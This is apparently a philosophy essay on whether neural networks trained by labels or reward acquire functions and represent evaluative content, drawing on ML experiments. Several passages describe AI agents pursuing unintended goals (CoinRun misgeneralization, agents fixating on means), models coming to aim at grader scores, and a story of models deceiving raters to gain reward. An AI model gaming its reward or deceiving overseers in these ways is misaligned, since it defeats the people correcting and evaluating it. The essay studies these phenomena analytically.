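Dretske would have rejected the example. He wrote in 1993, Butlin reports, that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because genuine intelligence has to come from learning and artificial intelligence cannot. Butlin finds this surprising, since *Explaining Behavior* mentions learning in neural networks. Dretske excluded devices built by engineers because the engineer's knowledge explains their wiring. That is true of a thermostat, but AlexNet's engineers chose the pictures, the labels and the learning rule without knowing which pattern would end up connected to "panda". A dog trainer also chooses which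 behavior to reward, and the dog still learns. Dretske therefore seems to be wrong about the parts of a network that training has shaped.

AlexNet's training is less clearly recruitment by *reward*, because the label "panda" came with the picture whatever AlexNet answered, just as the shock reached the sea slug whatever the slug did. Lockery and Stich would presumably count both as recruitment. But Dretske's conditions don't include reward, so we can't use them to tell whether reward makes a difference.

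### Learning from what an output leads to

Butlin adds a condition about instrumental value, which an output has if it helps to bring good results later, for example by changing the situation the system faces next. On Butlin's view, an agent's outputs must come from a learning process that is influenced by information about which inputs follow which outputs, and that has the function of increasing some kind of feedback, such as reward, over a whole episode of interaction.

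A system that learned to play Atari video games meets this condition. It received the pixels on the screen and the change in score after each move. A move could leave the score unchanged but still be necessary to reach a part of the game where high scores were possible, and the system learned the value of such moves through a form of temporal difference learning. In contrast, AlexNet's answer about one picture had no effect on which picture came next, and its learning rule couldn't have used such an effect.

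Butlin applies the condition to several other cases:

| System | Agent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A reward-trained game player after engineers stop its learning | Yes | Its moves still result from learning that was sensitive to their later effects |
| A network that learns from labels to copy that player's moves | No | The copying process took no account of what the moves led to |
| A planner that receives a complete model of its environment | No | Its behavior doesn't come from learning |
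| A learner choosing among slot machines | Usually not | Its choices don't change the situation it faces next |
| A language model trained only to predict text | No | Its guesses during training don't affect which text comes next |

The copy could play exactly as well as the original. A move's usefulness explains why the original player made it, and so why it is in the copy's training data, but the copy would have learned useless moves just as readily. Butlin accepts this consequence because the view makes agency depend on a system's history as well as its present dispositions.

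The verdict on language models applies only to the first stage of their training. When a model is in use, each word it produces becomes part of the text it continues, so its outputs affect its later inputs. But training on predicting existing text gave it no opportunity to learn to exploit this. InstructGPT, one of Butlin's examples, was then trained further with reinforcement learning to give answers that people judged to be better. Whether this stage meets the condition depends on what we count as an output. If each word is an output, early words change the text the model has to continue, and a reward at the end of the answer can strengthen words that were useful for what followed. If the whole answer is a single output and the exchange then ends, that output can't affect later inputs, so the model is in the same position as the slot machine player.

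The slot machine case also shows that Butlin's condition doesn't separate reward from labels. The learner that chose between A and B got an immediate reward, and its choices didn't affect what it faced next, so it isn't an agent by this standard. Dretske's bird is in nearly the same position if each peck brings grain at once and doesn't affect where the next grain lies. Yet the bird was the original example of recruitment by reward. The rat that learns to jump the barrier comes closer to meeting the condition, because jumping changes what happens to it ten seconds later.

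A system may meet the condition without having any state that represents usefulness. The condition concerns what influences learning, and a policy learner can meet it while storing only preferences for actions, which are plausibly directive. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that systems that search ahead using a model of their environment may act for reasons. One such system, which Butlin describes in the earlier paper, stores a table of the situation it expects after each action and another of the reward it expects in each situation. It adds up the expected rewards for every sequence of actions up to a fixed length. These expected rewards are better candidates for evaluative content than AlexNet's panda pattern, but they could still be just forecasts of a signal.

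### An answer from a teacher and an answer from trying

The learning rules themselves show how close labels and rewards can be. Suppose a learner has a preference for each possible output, as in the example of A and B. The standard form of label training changes each preference like this:

new preference = old preference + rate × (1 if this output is correct, otherwise 0, minus its probability)

The policy learning rule from that example has a similar form:

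new preference = old preference + rate × reward × (1 if the learner chose this output, otherwise 0, minus its probability)

Suppose a picture shows a cat, and the learner considers "cat", "dog" and "fox" equally probable. With a rate of 1, the preferences change as follows:

| What happens | "Cat" | "Dog" | "Fox" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A teacher gives the label "cat" | +0.667 | −0.333 | −0.333 |
| The learner tries "cat" and gets a reward of 1 | +0.667 | −0.333 | −0.333 |
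| The learner tries "dog" and gets a reward of 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The learner tries "dog" and gets a reward of −1 | +0.333 | −0.667 | +0.333 |

The two rules make identical changes to the learner's preferences when it chooses the correct output and gets a reward of 1. A real network calculates its preferences from its weights, and gradient descent passes these changes back through the network to work out how to change each weight, so the weight changes are identical too. Nobody could tell from the resulting network whether a teacher had supplied the answer or the network had found it by trying outputs.

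The rules differ when the learner is wrong. The label identifies the right answer, but a reward of −1 only makes "dog" less likely and raises "cat" and "fox" equally. On average, though, both rules change the learner in the same direction. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0, the learner tries "cat" a third of the time and learns nothing otherwise, so its average change is exactly a third of the change from the label. In general, the average change from reward is the change from the label multiplied by the current probability of the correct answer. With AlexNet's 1,000 categories, all equally probable at first, learning from reward would begin about a thousand times more slowly.

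This close match holds only when each input has one correct output and the reward comes immediately. If several moves in a game are good to different degrees, and their effects appear much later, a teacher must already know which move is best to give a useful label, but reward can improve a system in ways that nobody knew how to demonstrate.

### Selection versus instruction

Reward training could be described as selection and label training as instruction. Biologists once disagreed about whether antibodies, the proteins that bind to germs, form by instruction or selection. According to the instruction theory, the germ acts as a mold and gives the antibody its shape. According to the selection theory, which replaced it, the body already makes antibodies of many shapes, and a germ causes the cells making the ones that fit to multiply. If functions require selection, reward might give a network's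 states functions that labels could not.

This contrast does identify a difference in learning history. When the learner tries "cat" and gets a reward, its tendency to give that answer grows stronger because giving it led to the reward. A label can strengthen the same tendency before the learner has ever answered "cat", so no past effect of that answer could explain the change. But a training procedure can have features of both. Engineers could let a network try many answers, throw away the wrong ones, and then train it on the rest as if a teacher had supplied them. The last step is ordinary label training, but the answers come from the network's own attempts.

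The distinction also applies better to outputs than to inner states. Even in label training, AlexNet's panda pattern actually occurred, and gradient descent used its influence on the output to adjust the connections leading from it. Butlin can therefore describe training in general as preserving combinations of weights that have the right effects and changing those that have the wrong ones. On this description, the panda pattern can have a function even though AlexNet as a whole has no goal.

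Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, go further and call training a form of artificial selection. They argue that a set of weights gets its function from its role in reducing error, as a biological trait gets its function from what it was selected for. They acknowledge that mutations are random, whereas gradient descent changes weights to reduce error. But they consider this difference irrelevant to teleosemantics, because both processes provide a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal pursuit of it.

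They seem to be right about randomness. If mutations were slightly more likely to be useful than chance would predict, hearts could still have the function of pumping blood. The more important difference is that gradient descent doesn't try out rival weights. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that gradient descent calculates how much better or worse a model's predictions would have been if each weight had been slightly different. Nobody runs those slightly different models. The same is true of policy learning by gradient descent, in which the network tries out different *outputs* but not different weights. Reward therefore selects among the network's outputs, while a calculation determines how its weights change.

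Some training methods do try out rival weights. An evolution strategy makes copies of a network, changes each copy's weights at random, and measures how well each copy performs. In the simplest version, the best copy becomes the source of the next set of variants. This copying meets even Millikan's requirement that items with functions of their own reproduce. Versions for large networks usually combine the results from all the copies into one new set of weights.

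Suppose a network has only one weight, w, currently set to 1, and its score is −(w − 3)², which is highest when w is 3. An evolution strategy might test copies with weights of 0.9 and 1.1, which score −4.41 and −3.61. The score rises by 0.8 over a distance of 0.2, a slope of 4. Gradient descent (called gradient ascent when it raises a score) gets the same slope without testing any copies, by calculating the derivative, 2 × (3 − 1). With a learning rate of 0.1, both methods change the weight to 1.4.

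If functions require real rivals, the new weight might have a function when engineers tested the copies but not when they calculated the slope. This is consistent with historical theories of function, which already accept that identical items can differ in function. But it makes selection, in this strict sense, a poor basis for deciding what a network's states represent, because the weight does the same thing in both cases for nearly the same reason. Engineers can also use either method with rewards or with labels, so the presence of real rivals doesn't distinguish reward learning from learning with labels.

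### What would have to compete

Garson's theory requires an item to outlast rivals that share resources with it, so a useful change alone is not enough. Several things in a trained network might form a population of such rivals.

The most obvious candidates are the possible outputs. Their probabilities always add up to 1, so one output can become more likely only if others become less likely. In every row of the table for the cat picture, the changes add up to 0. Tendencies to give different answers therefore compete for control of what the network does, much as the red and blue synapses competed for control of the rat's mouth. But this kind of competition occurs whether the learner gets a reward or a label, so it isn't special to reward.

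Value estimates don't compete in this way. When the temporal difference rule raises the estimate for one action, it doesn't have to lower the estimate for another, so two excellent actions can both have high values. The rule also gives each estimate a target, which works like a provisional label. Garson's theory can give a function to a policy learner's preference for A, which reward strengthened at B's expense. It has more trouble with value estimates, which is awkward for anyone who hopes to get evaluative content from the theory, because value estimates are better candidates for that content. Value estimates could still have derived functions, or stabilized functions of the kind Shea describes.

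Individual weights aren't a promising population either. Training changes their values but usually not their number, so no weight outlasts another. Groups of weights that work together, often called circuits, are more like Garson's synapses, and researchers have observed competition between some circuits.

In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained small networks on labelled examples to do addition on a clock with 59 hours, where 40 plus 30 is 11. Such a network can solve the problem by arranging the numbers in a circle. There are 29 possible circles, each with the numbers in a different order. The network's random starting weights contain a faint trace of all 29, but usually only three to five remain after training.

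The circles seem to compete for limited resources. More of them survived when Ding and colleagues gave the network longer lists of numbers to store its representations in. The researchers also varied weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so that a circuit fades unless training keeps rebuilding it. Without weight decay, all the circles survived and the network failed on sums it hadn't practiced. As they increased the decay, fewer circles survived. This is a fairly direct test of Garson's condition, since removing the limit on resources removed the competition.

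The theory also requires that the winning circles survived because of what they did, which is less certain. A circle with a stronger trace in the starting weights was more likely to survive, and one that the researchers made much stronger than the rest nearly always did, but starting strength isn't something a circle does. A circle whose strength grew quickly, or shrank slowly, in the first few steps also had a better chance, which may reflect how much it was already helping. Most plausibly, usefulness explains why any circles survived, and luck partly explains which ones did.

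The circles also depend on each other. When Ding and colleagues left a trained network with only one circle, it couldn't do the task. With two circles it still made considerable errors, and with three it made almost none. The circles could still form a population, since Garson allows that cooperation can unite the members of one. But their dependence makes it harder to say that any single circle has the function of getting the sum right.

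In another study, rival strategies shared some parts. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained a small transformer, the type of network that language models use. It saw two handwritten characters with their labels and then had to label a third character, which matched one of them. It could either copy the matching example's label or remember which of the two labels usually went with that character in training. To find out which it was doing, the researchers swapped the two labels. Early in training the network followed the swapped labels, but later it used the label it remembered.

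Both strategies relied on the same components in the network's second layer, which found a label and copied it to the output. The switch happened in the first layer, where attention heads, the components that determine what information the network combines, took on a new role. When the researchers put the final second layer into earlier versions of the network, those versions behaved almost the same as before, except at the very start of training. The shared parts even helped the losing strategy. A network struggled to learn from data that required the copying strategy, but learned quickly when given the second layer of a network that had ended up relying on memory. Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition".

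Here usefulness does help to explain which strategy persisted. When the researchers made copying easier, by making the matching example identical to the character the network had to label, the copying strategy lasted. But no item in the first layer outlasted another, since the same heads remained and did something different. Garson could say that one disposition of the heads outlasted another, as he says of the pigeon's disposition to peck. The second layer is a harder case. Both strategies used it, so its function can't come from one strategy outlasting the other. Yet it plainly has a function, which is to copy the right label, and this stayed the same throughout.

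Both studies used labels, so competition among circuits doesn't require reward. If competition is enough to give a state a function, states in networks like AlexNet can have functions. If competition is necessary, a circle would lose its function when engineers turned off weight decay, just as the red synapse would have no function in a rat that had only ever met red food. Shea's account avoids this result because it bases function on whether feedback stabilized an outcome, not on whether a circuit outcompeted others.

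### Training as a lifetime or as evolution

Training a network might correspond to an animal's learning or to the evolution of its species. For Dretske, this determines whether the network is more like the bird, whose own experience connected seeing red to pecking, or the moth, which inherited its response to bats.

How gradient descent works suggests that training is more like learning than evolution. Natural selection can change a brain only by changing the genes that build it. *Deep Differences* points out that the human genome has about 3 billion DNA bases, or roughly 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. Gradient descent adjusts every weight directly, so it can encode far more detail in them. It also works within a fixed arrangement of connections, while evolution can discover new ways of building an organism. In both respects, gradient descent resembles changes in the synapses of a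 single brain.

The way people use trained networks suggests the opposite, that training corresponds to evolution and each conversation to a short lifetime. A company often stops changing a model's weights after training and then runs many copies of it. Each copy gets its weights from a file, as a moth gets its wiring from its parents' genes, without going through training itself. A copy can also learn during use without any change to its weights. In the study by Singh and colleagues, for example, the copying strategy let the network use pairings of characters and labels that had not appeared in training.

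Dretske's reason for separating the bird from the moth favors the first comparison during training, since a connection in AlexNet changed because of what AlexNet's own states had correlated with. It supports that comparison less strongly for a copy, unless we count the copy as a continuation of the network that did the learning. Butlin holds that a system remains an agent after its learning stops, because its outputs still result from the right kind of process. This reasoning seems to cover copies, since the original training also explains their outputs.

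*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) argues that a theory that bases content only on evolutionary history will struggle with language models, which do complex cognitive tasks but never evolved. It recommends Shea's broader approach instead. Shea accepts that a person who formed by accident would at first have no settled content but would acquire some by learning from feedback. A network with random weights is in a similar position when training begins.

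Whether training is more like a network's lifetime or its evolution matters more for evaluative content. Evolution plausibly gives animals a scale of good and bad. If training is only the network's lifetime, no earlier process has given it such a scale. If training is its evolution, the training reward might supply one. But an engineer can attach reward to anything, such as a game score or a rater's approval, whether or not it otherwise matters to the network. Calling training evolution would not bring the learner that avoids the word "Tuesday" any closer to representing Tuesdays as bad for it.

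### Functions from design and use

A rival view is that a network's states don't get their functions from training. Networks are artifacts, and people usually explain an artifact's function by citing what someone made it for or uses it for. A stone from a beach gets the function of holding down paper when someone uses it as a paperweight.

This is harder to apply to a network's parts. According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, Hurshman argued in 2024 that the components of opaque networks don't get functions from anyone's intentions, because engineers have no beliefs about how those components work. The abstract replies that intentions can give a component a function indirectly. A system's "deployment function" is whatever people design, deploy or use it to do, and a component's function is whatever it does that contributes to that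 deployment function.

Roman concrete, for example, lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans couldn't have known about the plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea. According to the abstract, the minerals therefore had the function of forming plates. Similarly, if a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, a component that helps by carrying information about where cities are has the function of carrying that information, even if training rewarded the chatbot only for predicting text. If the component carries the wrong information about Paris, it fails to perform its function, and the chatbot misrepresents where Paris is.

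The main argument for this view is that it fits what researchers want from explanations of a network's inner workings. They usually want to predict or prevent failures in the tasks people now use the network for, and its training history may be a poor guide to those tasks. This is a good reason to describe networks by their deployment functions when the aim is to make them useful, but a weaker reason to think that those functions determine what the network represents. If a zoo used AlexNet to find pandas and a designer used it to find black and white patterns, then on this view the same inner state would represent pandas at the zoo and patterns in the studio, although nothing in the network had changed.

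Garson's objection to basing functions on someone's interests is weaker here. Human intentions could get their content from evolution and learning, and a network's states could then get theirs from human intentions without circularity. But in that case the network's content would depend on ours, as a thermometer's does.

Deployment functions are also badly suited to evaluative content. Suppose a company uses a network to predict how highly people will rate an answer, and one of the network's inner states helps by tracking whether the answer is useful to them. The state might then represent the answer as good, and would be wrong if the answer was useless. But the answer would be good for those people, so the state could be accurate about their interests while representing nothing as good or bad for the network.

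## What networks trained by reward represent

Even if training gives a network's states functions, the training history usually fits several descriptions of what those states are about, just as the frog's evolutionary history does for its fly detector. With networks, though, researchers can easily change the environment after training so that the descriptions pick out different things, then see which one the network follows.

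### A coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The network received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no reward for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the network still played competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization, because the network keeps its skills but seems to pursue something other than what brought reward.

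The number of coins a network collects can hide this, because a character that always runs right will hit many by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a network with the same kind of training got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent.

Suppose a state, E, occurs whenever more of the level lies to the right, and makes the character run that way. Theories of content disagree about E once the character has run past the coin:

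| Theory | What E represents | After the character passes the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske | Probably "coin ahead" | False |
| Papineau | "Coin ahead", since running right succeeds when it leads to the coin | False |
| Neander | "More level ahead", since E responds to that | True |
| Directive view | "Run right" | Neither true nor false |

Dretske's rule favors the coin because touching it brought the reward, but in training E indicated the end of the level just as reliably. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of training levels made the networks go for it much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that a network trained with coins spread over the last fifth of each level could find them anywhere.

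None of these contents is evaluative. The network's critic is a better candidate, since it estimated future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was there. When they let the character pass through the end wall, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the character kept running right in all 114 cases. The actor and the critic had therefore learned different things from the same rewards, and the critic's estimates weren't controlling the character's movement at that moment. The high estimate was false when there was no coin at the wall, but only as a forecast of reward.

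### Preferences between unfamiliar options

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied more systematically what networks pursue outside training. They trained 108 networks to reach one object in a maze, such as a red cross, and trained most of them again on a second object. They then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the network reached first, for 276 pairs of objects.

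These networks had never had to choose between objects, but their choices were largely consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each network, and these scores correctly predicted which object the network would favor in 89.73 percent of the pairs not used to calculate them. Reward training can therefore produce something like a common scale without any practice at comparing objects. But the predictions depend only on the difference between two scores, as with a policy learner's preferences, so they don't show that the network represents how good each object is.

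The scores also depended on the order of training. Networks still favored features of their first goal after training on the second had made those features irrelevant. If the two goals shared a feature, such as being a cross, the networks learned to value the second goal's other feature much less. Familiar cues can similarly limit what rats learn.

### Water, food and lava

Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, studied a critic in a setting where what kept an agent alive could differ from what earned it reward. Their network played Crafter, a game in which a character loses health if it runs out of food, water or energy. It received a reward of 1 the first time it completed each of 22 tasks, such as collecting stone, 0.1 for each health point gained, and -0.1 for each health point lost.

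The researchers changed one detail of a scene at a time and recorded the critic's estimate. In 82 percent of scenes, nearby water raised the estimate most when the character was out of water and low on health. The figure for food was 83 percent. The critic had also learned that a diamond is valuable only to a character with an iron pickaxe.

The estimates for water look a lot like "water would be good for me now". But in 69 percent of 10,000 test games, the character walked into lava and died. Death by lava carried no penalty, whereas slowly losing health did. Even a lost health point that came back ten steps later left a small net loss, because the discount was 0.99:

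−0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ −0.01

Just before the character entered the lava, the critic's estimate was negative in 72 percent of cases, although the character had full health in 57 percent. Naderi and colleagues call states with negative estimates "depressed", but a low forecast of reward is weak evidence of anything like depression.

Those negative estimates may have been about right as forecasts of reward, but they were badly wrong if they represented what was good for the character and staying alive was good for it. This network has no evolutionary history that would favor the second reading. When the researchers added a penalty of 2 for dying, the character stopped walking into lava. The penalty changed what the network learned without making death any worse for the character.

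### Reward as a cause and reward as an aim

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that networks trained by reward won't come to care primarily about reward. Turner writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves" into a network. If engineers reward a robot for picking up trash, training strengthens the computations that led it to do so, such as recognizing trash and moving toward it. Turner concludes that we shouldn't read the reward as a statement of how good each outcome is.

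Sam Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"* restates the core of this argument. In most training, reward is a number that the training program uses to change the model's weights. Ringer questions a common story in which people give a model reward when they approve of its actions, and the model learns to deceive them to get more, because this story treats reward as something the model receives, like a biscuit.

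In Dretske's terms, reward is part of the structuring cause of what the network does. Similarly, the bird's C represents red pellets, not the reward that gave C control over pecking. But grain was rewarding because of the bird's hunger, which is a state of the bird, while a coin is rewarding because of a line in the training program, which isn't part of the network and usually isn't running when people use the network. Dretske's theory might therefore allow a network to have beliefs but no desires of its own, unless we count the training program as part of the learner.

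Reward could still become an aim. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* explains that training may favor a single goal that applies in every context, because widely useful patterns get strengthened more often. For example, a model may have a state that indicates how a grader will score its answer. That state predicts reward across many tasks, so training could lead the model to use it. Turner seems right that a network needn't aim at reward, but whether it does so depends partly on which indicators it has.

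A network can also learn to pursue a means as if it were the end. Langosco and colleagues rewarded a network only for opening chests, in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it took detours to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although it couldn't use the extra ones. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a related failure in the game Montezuma's Revenge, where a character climbs a ladder on its way to a key. Being on the top rung had high value because of what could come next, but the learned reward function treated it as rewarding in itself, so the trained agent stayed there indefinitely.

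### Training with and without a critic

Whether learning produces value estimates depends partly on the training method. The networks in the coin, maze and Crafter experiments learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method. Engineers have also used PPO to train language models, often with a separate critic network that they discard after training, so that the model people use is only the actor.

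Many reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through problems step by step, learn without a critic. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its R1 model (2025) with group relative policy optimization. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the training program adjusts each answer's reward:

adjusted reward = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

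Suppose the model writes eight answers, and correct ones get a reward of 1. If two are correct, each of those gets an adjusted reward of about 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If six are correct, each correct answer gets only 0.58. If all eight are correct, every adjusted reward is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. The group's average reward is a rough estimate of the reward to expect, but the program calculates it outside the model and then discards it.

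The model might develop value estimates anyway. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, motivate this idea with a formula for an ideal learner that keeps some randomness in its choices:

log probability of an action = (value of the action − value of the situation) / temperature

The temperature sets how random the choices are. Xu and colleagues suggest that a capable policy may contain information about value. But if every action became worth 50 more, the value of the situation would also rise by 50, and the probability of choosing each action would stay the same. The policy therefore determines how actions compare but not how good the situation is, so we have to look inside real models to find out whether they represent how good it is.

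### Value signals in language models

Xu and colleagues trained a probe, a small separate network that reads a model's internal activity. They used temporal difference learning to train it to predict whether the model's final answer would be correct. Less than 1 percent of the neurons in a layer gave the probe nearly all the information it needed, and the researchers call these value neurons.

The probe's predictions were only moderately good before the model had written anything. They averaged 0.67 across four models and two sets of questions, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Predictions from question length alone scored 0.62, so some of what the probe detects may be simple signs of difficulty.

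The researchers also tested whether value neurons causally affect performance. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 75.2 percent of a set of math problems. When the researchers set the top 1 percent of value neurons in a single layer to zero, accuracy fell to an average of 20.3 percent across the four layers they tried. Setting the same number of random neurons to zero left accuracy at 74.6 percent. In one layer, they also tested recall of facts, which changed little when the value neurons were set to zero.

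Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, partly because some of these neurons may just be unusually active. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish between a state that carries information, one that carries it in a form the system could use, and one that the system actually uses. The probe shows that the neurons carry information about success. Silencing them shows that the model depends on them for something, but not that it uses them as estimates of success. A more informative test would be to raise their activity slightly and see whether the model became more likely to continue with its current approach.

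The researchers also found what they call dopamine neurons, whose activity tracks changes in the chance of success during an answer. One neuron's activity peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a logical error. Using a probe on such neurons to choose among four possible next paragraphs raised average accuracy to 72.3 percent, compared with 66.1 percent for random choices. The information can therefore guide reasoning, at least when an outside program uses it. But representing that an answer will probably be correct is still a forecast, and these experiments don't show that the model represents being correct as good.

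### What reward training adds to pretraining

Value neurons may exist before reward training begins. Xu and colleagues compared two models that different teams had trained by reward from the same base model, one with PPO and one with a group-relative method. The positions of the two models' value neurons overlapped more than chance would predict. One likely explanation is that both models inherited these neurons from pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. If so, reward may recruit indicators that the model already has, as it recruited the bird's C.

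Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found some support for this picture. Reward-trained models did better than their base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but with many attempts, the base models solved as many problems or more. Reward seemed to make good answers more likely without adding new ones.

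In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues (2025) reply that longer training on more varied tasks lets a model solve some problems that its base model never solves. A base model given hundreds of attempts can also reach a correct number through faulty reasoning, which makes it look more capable than it is. Both groups studied fairly small models, so their results are a poor guide to how much reward training adds to the strongest systems of 2026.

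*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee et al., 2025) found that reward training changed only about 5 to 30 percent of a model's weights. This fits the idea that reward mostly connects existing indicators to new outputs. But it is weak evidence by itself, because 5 percent of several billion weights is still many, and the changes were spread through nearly the whole network.

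Recruitment of this kind would mean that a language model resembles Dretske's bird more closely than a network that starts from random weights does. It would also mean that reward training may not be the source of the content. If a state already indicated that a proof has a gap, reward could give that state control over what the model writes next without turning it into a state about good and bad.

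### Learning from reward within one context

A language model can also learn from reward while its weights stay fixed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) had Meta's Llama 3 70B play a simple game. The model first chose left or right, which led to one of two situations but brought no reward. It then chose again and received a reward. The prompt included its earlier choices and rewards, along with instructions to get as much reward as possible.

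Over 30 rounds, the model often learned the best choices. A temporal difference model fit its behavior better than a model that considered only immediate reward. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activity into simpler features, isolated one feature that had a correlation of 0.58 with the prediction error. Switching this feature off made the model do worse at the game and behave less like a temporal difference learner.

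This is better evidence of value learning than a probe alone provides, but Demircan and colleagues point out that the ability emerged from training to predict text rather than from reward training. They also found features resembling temporal difference signals when the model predicted a random walk around a set of connected points, with no reward. As with the weather forecaster, such signals needn't concern anything good or bad.

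This is also not recruitment in Dretske's sense, because no connection in the network changes. What the model has learned depends on the text in its context and is gone when the conversation ends. The numbers counted as rewards only because the model had instructions to collect them. If its instructions had been to get as *little* reward as possible, the same numbers should have counted against a choice. Reversing the instructions in an experiment could show whether the feature tracks the size of the number or how well the choice serves the task.

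### Human feedback and the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that some language models have states that are about the world and not just about text. On their account, such a state must carry information about something in the world, and learning or selection must have given it the function of doing so.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think text can satisfy the first condition. Most people have never seen enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they learned of it from others. A model trained on human writing is in a similar position. For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière appeal mainly to reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank a model's answers by standards such as honesty and helpfulness. A second network learns to predict the rankings, and its predictions become the reward. Since honest answers have to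 match the facts, the model acquires the function of producing true statements, and it misrepresents when it produces a false one. Coelho Mollo and Millière add, more tentatively, that learning within a context can create similar functions that last only as long as the task. They don't claim that such models understand anything.

In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2023) replies that this connection to the world belongs to the raters. A frog goes hungry when its fly detector fails, but a language model succeeds or fails according to whether people approve of its text, and it receives only a number from them. Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a model to Mars. Their use of "outside" soon changes because going outside can kill them, but the model keeps recommending stepping outside for fresh air until someone trains it on new text.

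The Mars case doesn't clearly count against the model's having content. The model's advice is dangerous because it is false, and a theory of content is supposed to allow for such errors. Feedback that passes through a person can still depend on the world. A dog trainer decides when a dog gets a biscuit, but the dog can learn about sheep from the trainer's decisions.

A stronger version of Cojocariu's objection concerns which content the model acquires. Raters reward what they *believe* is true, so "raters will approve of this" fits the training history at least as well as "this is true". Rewards based on automatic checks of a proof or program avoid that problem. In a later post on the Brains blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière also point to robots whose training links what they perceive to the success of their actions. They acknowledge that a network's contents may be "alien", matching no human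 concept.

### Good for the model or for its users

Cojocariu's contrast with the frog matters more for evaluative content. The dog's biscuit is good for the dog, but a high rating isn't obviously good for the model. When a model learns which answers are helpful or harmful, the ones helped or harmed are normally people.

This is true even if, as de Font-Reaulx holds, rewards are only evidence of value. In a related approach, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, value depends on a person's preferences, which a machine has to infer from the person's behavior. The machine could predict every reward correctly and still be wrong about value. But it would be wrong about what was good by the person's standards, so its estimates would pass the accuracy test only if we changed "good for the creature" to "good for someone".

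Training preserves some of a network's dispositions and removes others, but what preserves a disposition can be bad for the agent that has it. In Crafter, training preserved the disposition to walk into lava, which killed the character every time. This counts against defining a model's own good as whatever helps it persist.

A robot that had to keep its battery charged and its joints intact would be a better candidate. Training might give one of its states the function of tracking damage because tracking it kept the robot working. That state could misrepresent the robot's condition, and the error would affect whether the robot kept running. But its engineers could just as easily reward it for draining its battery, and training would then shape its estimates to favor that.
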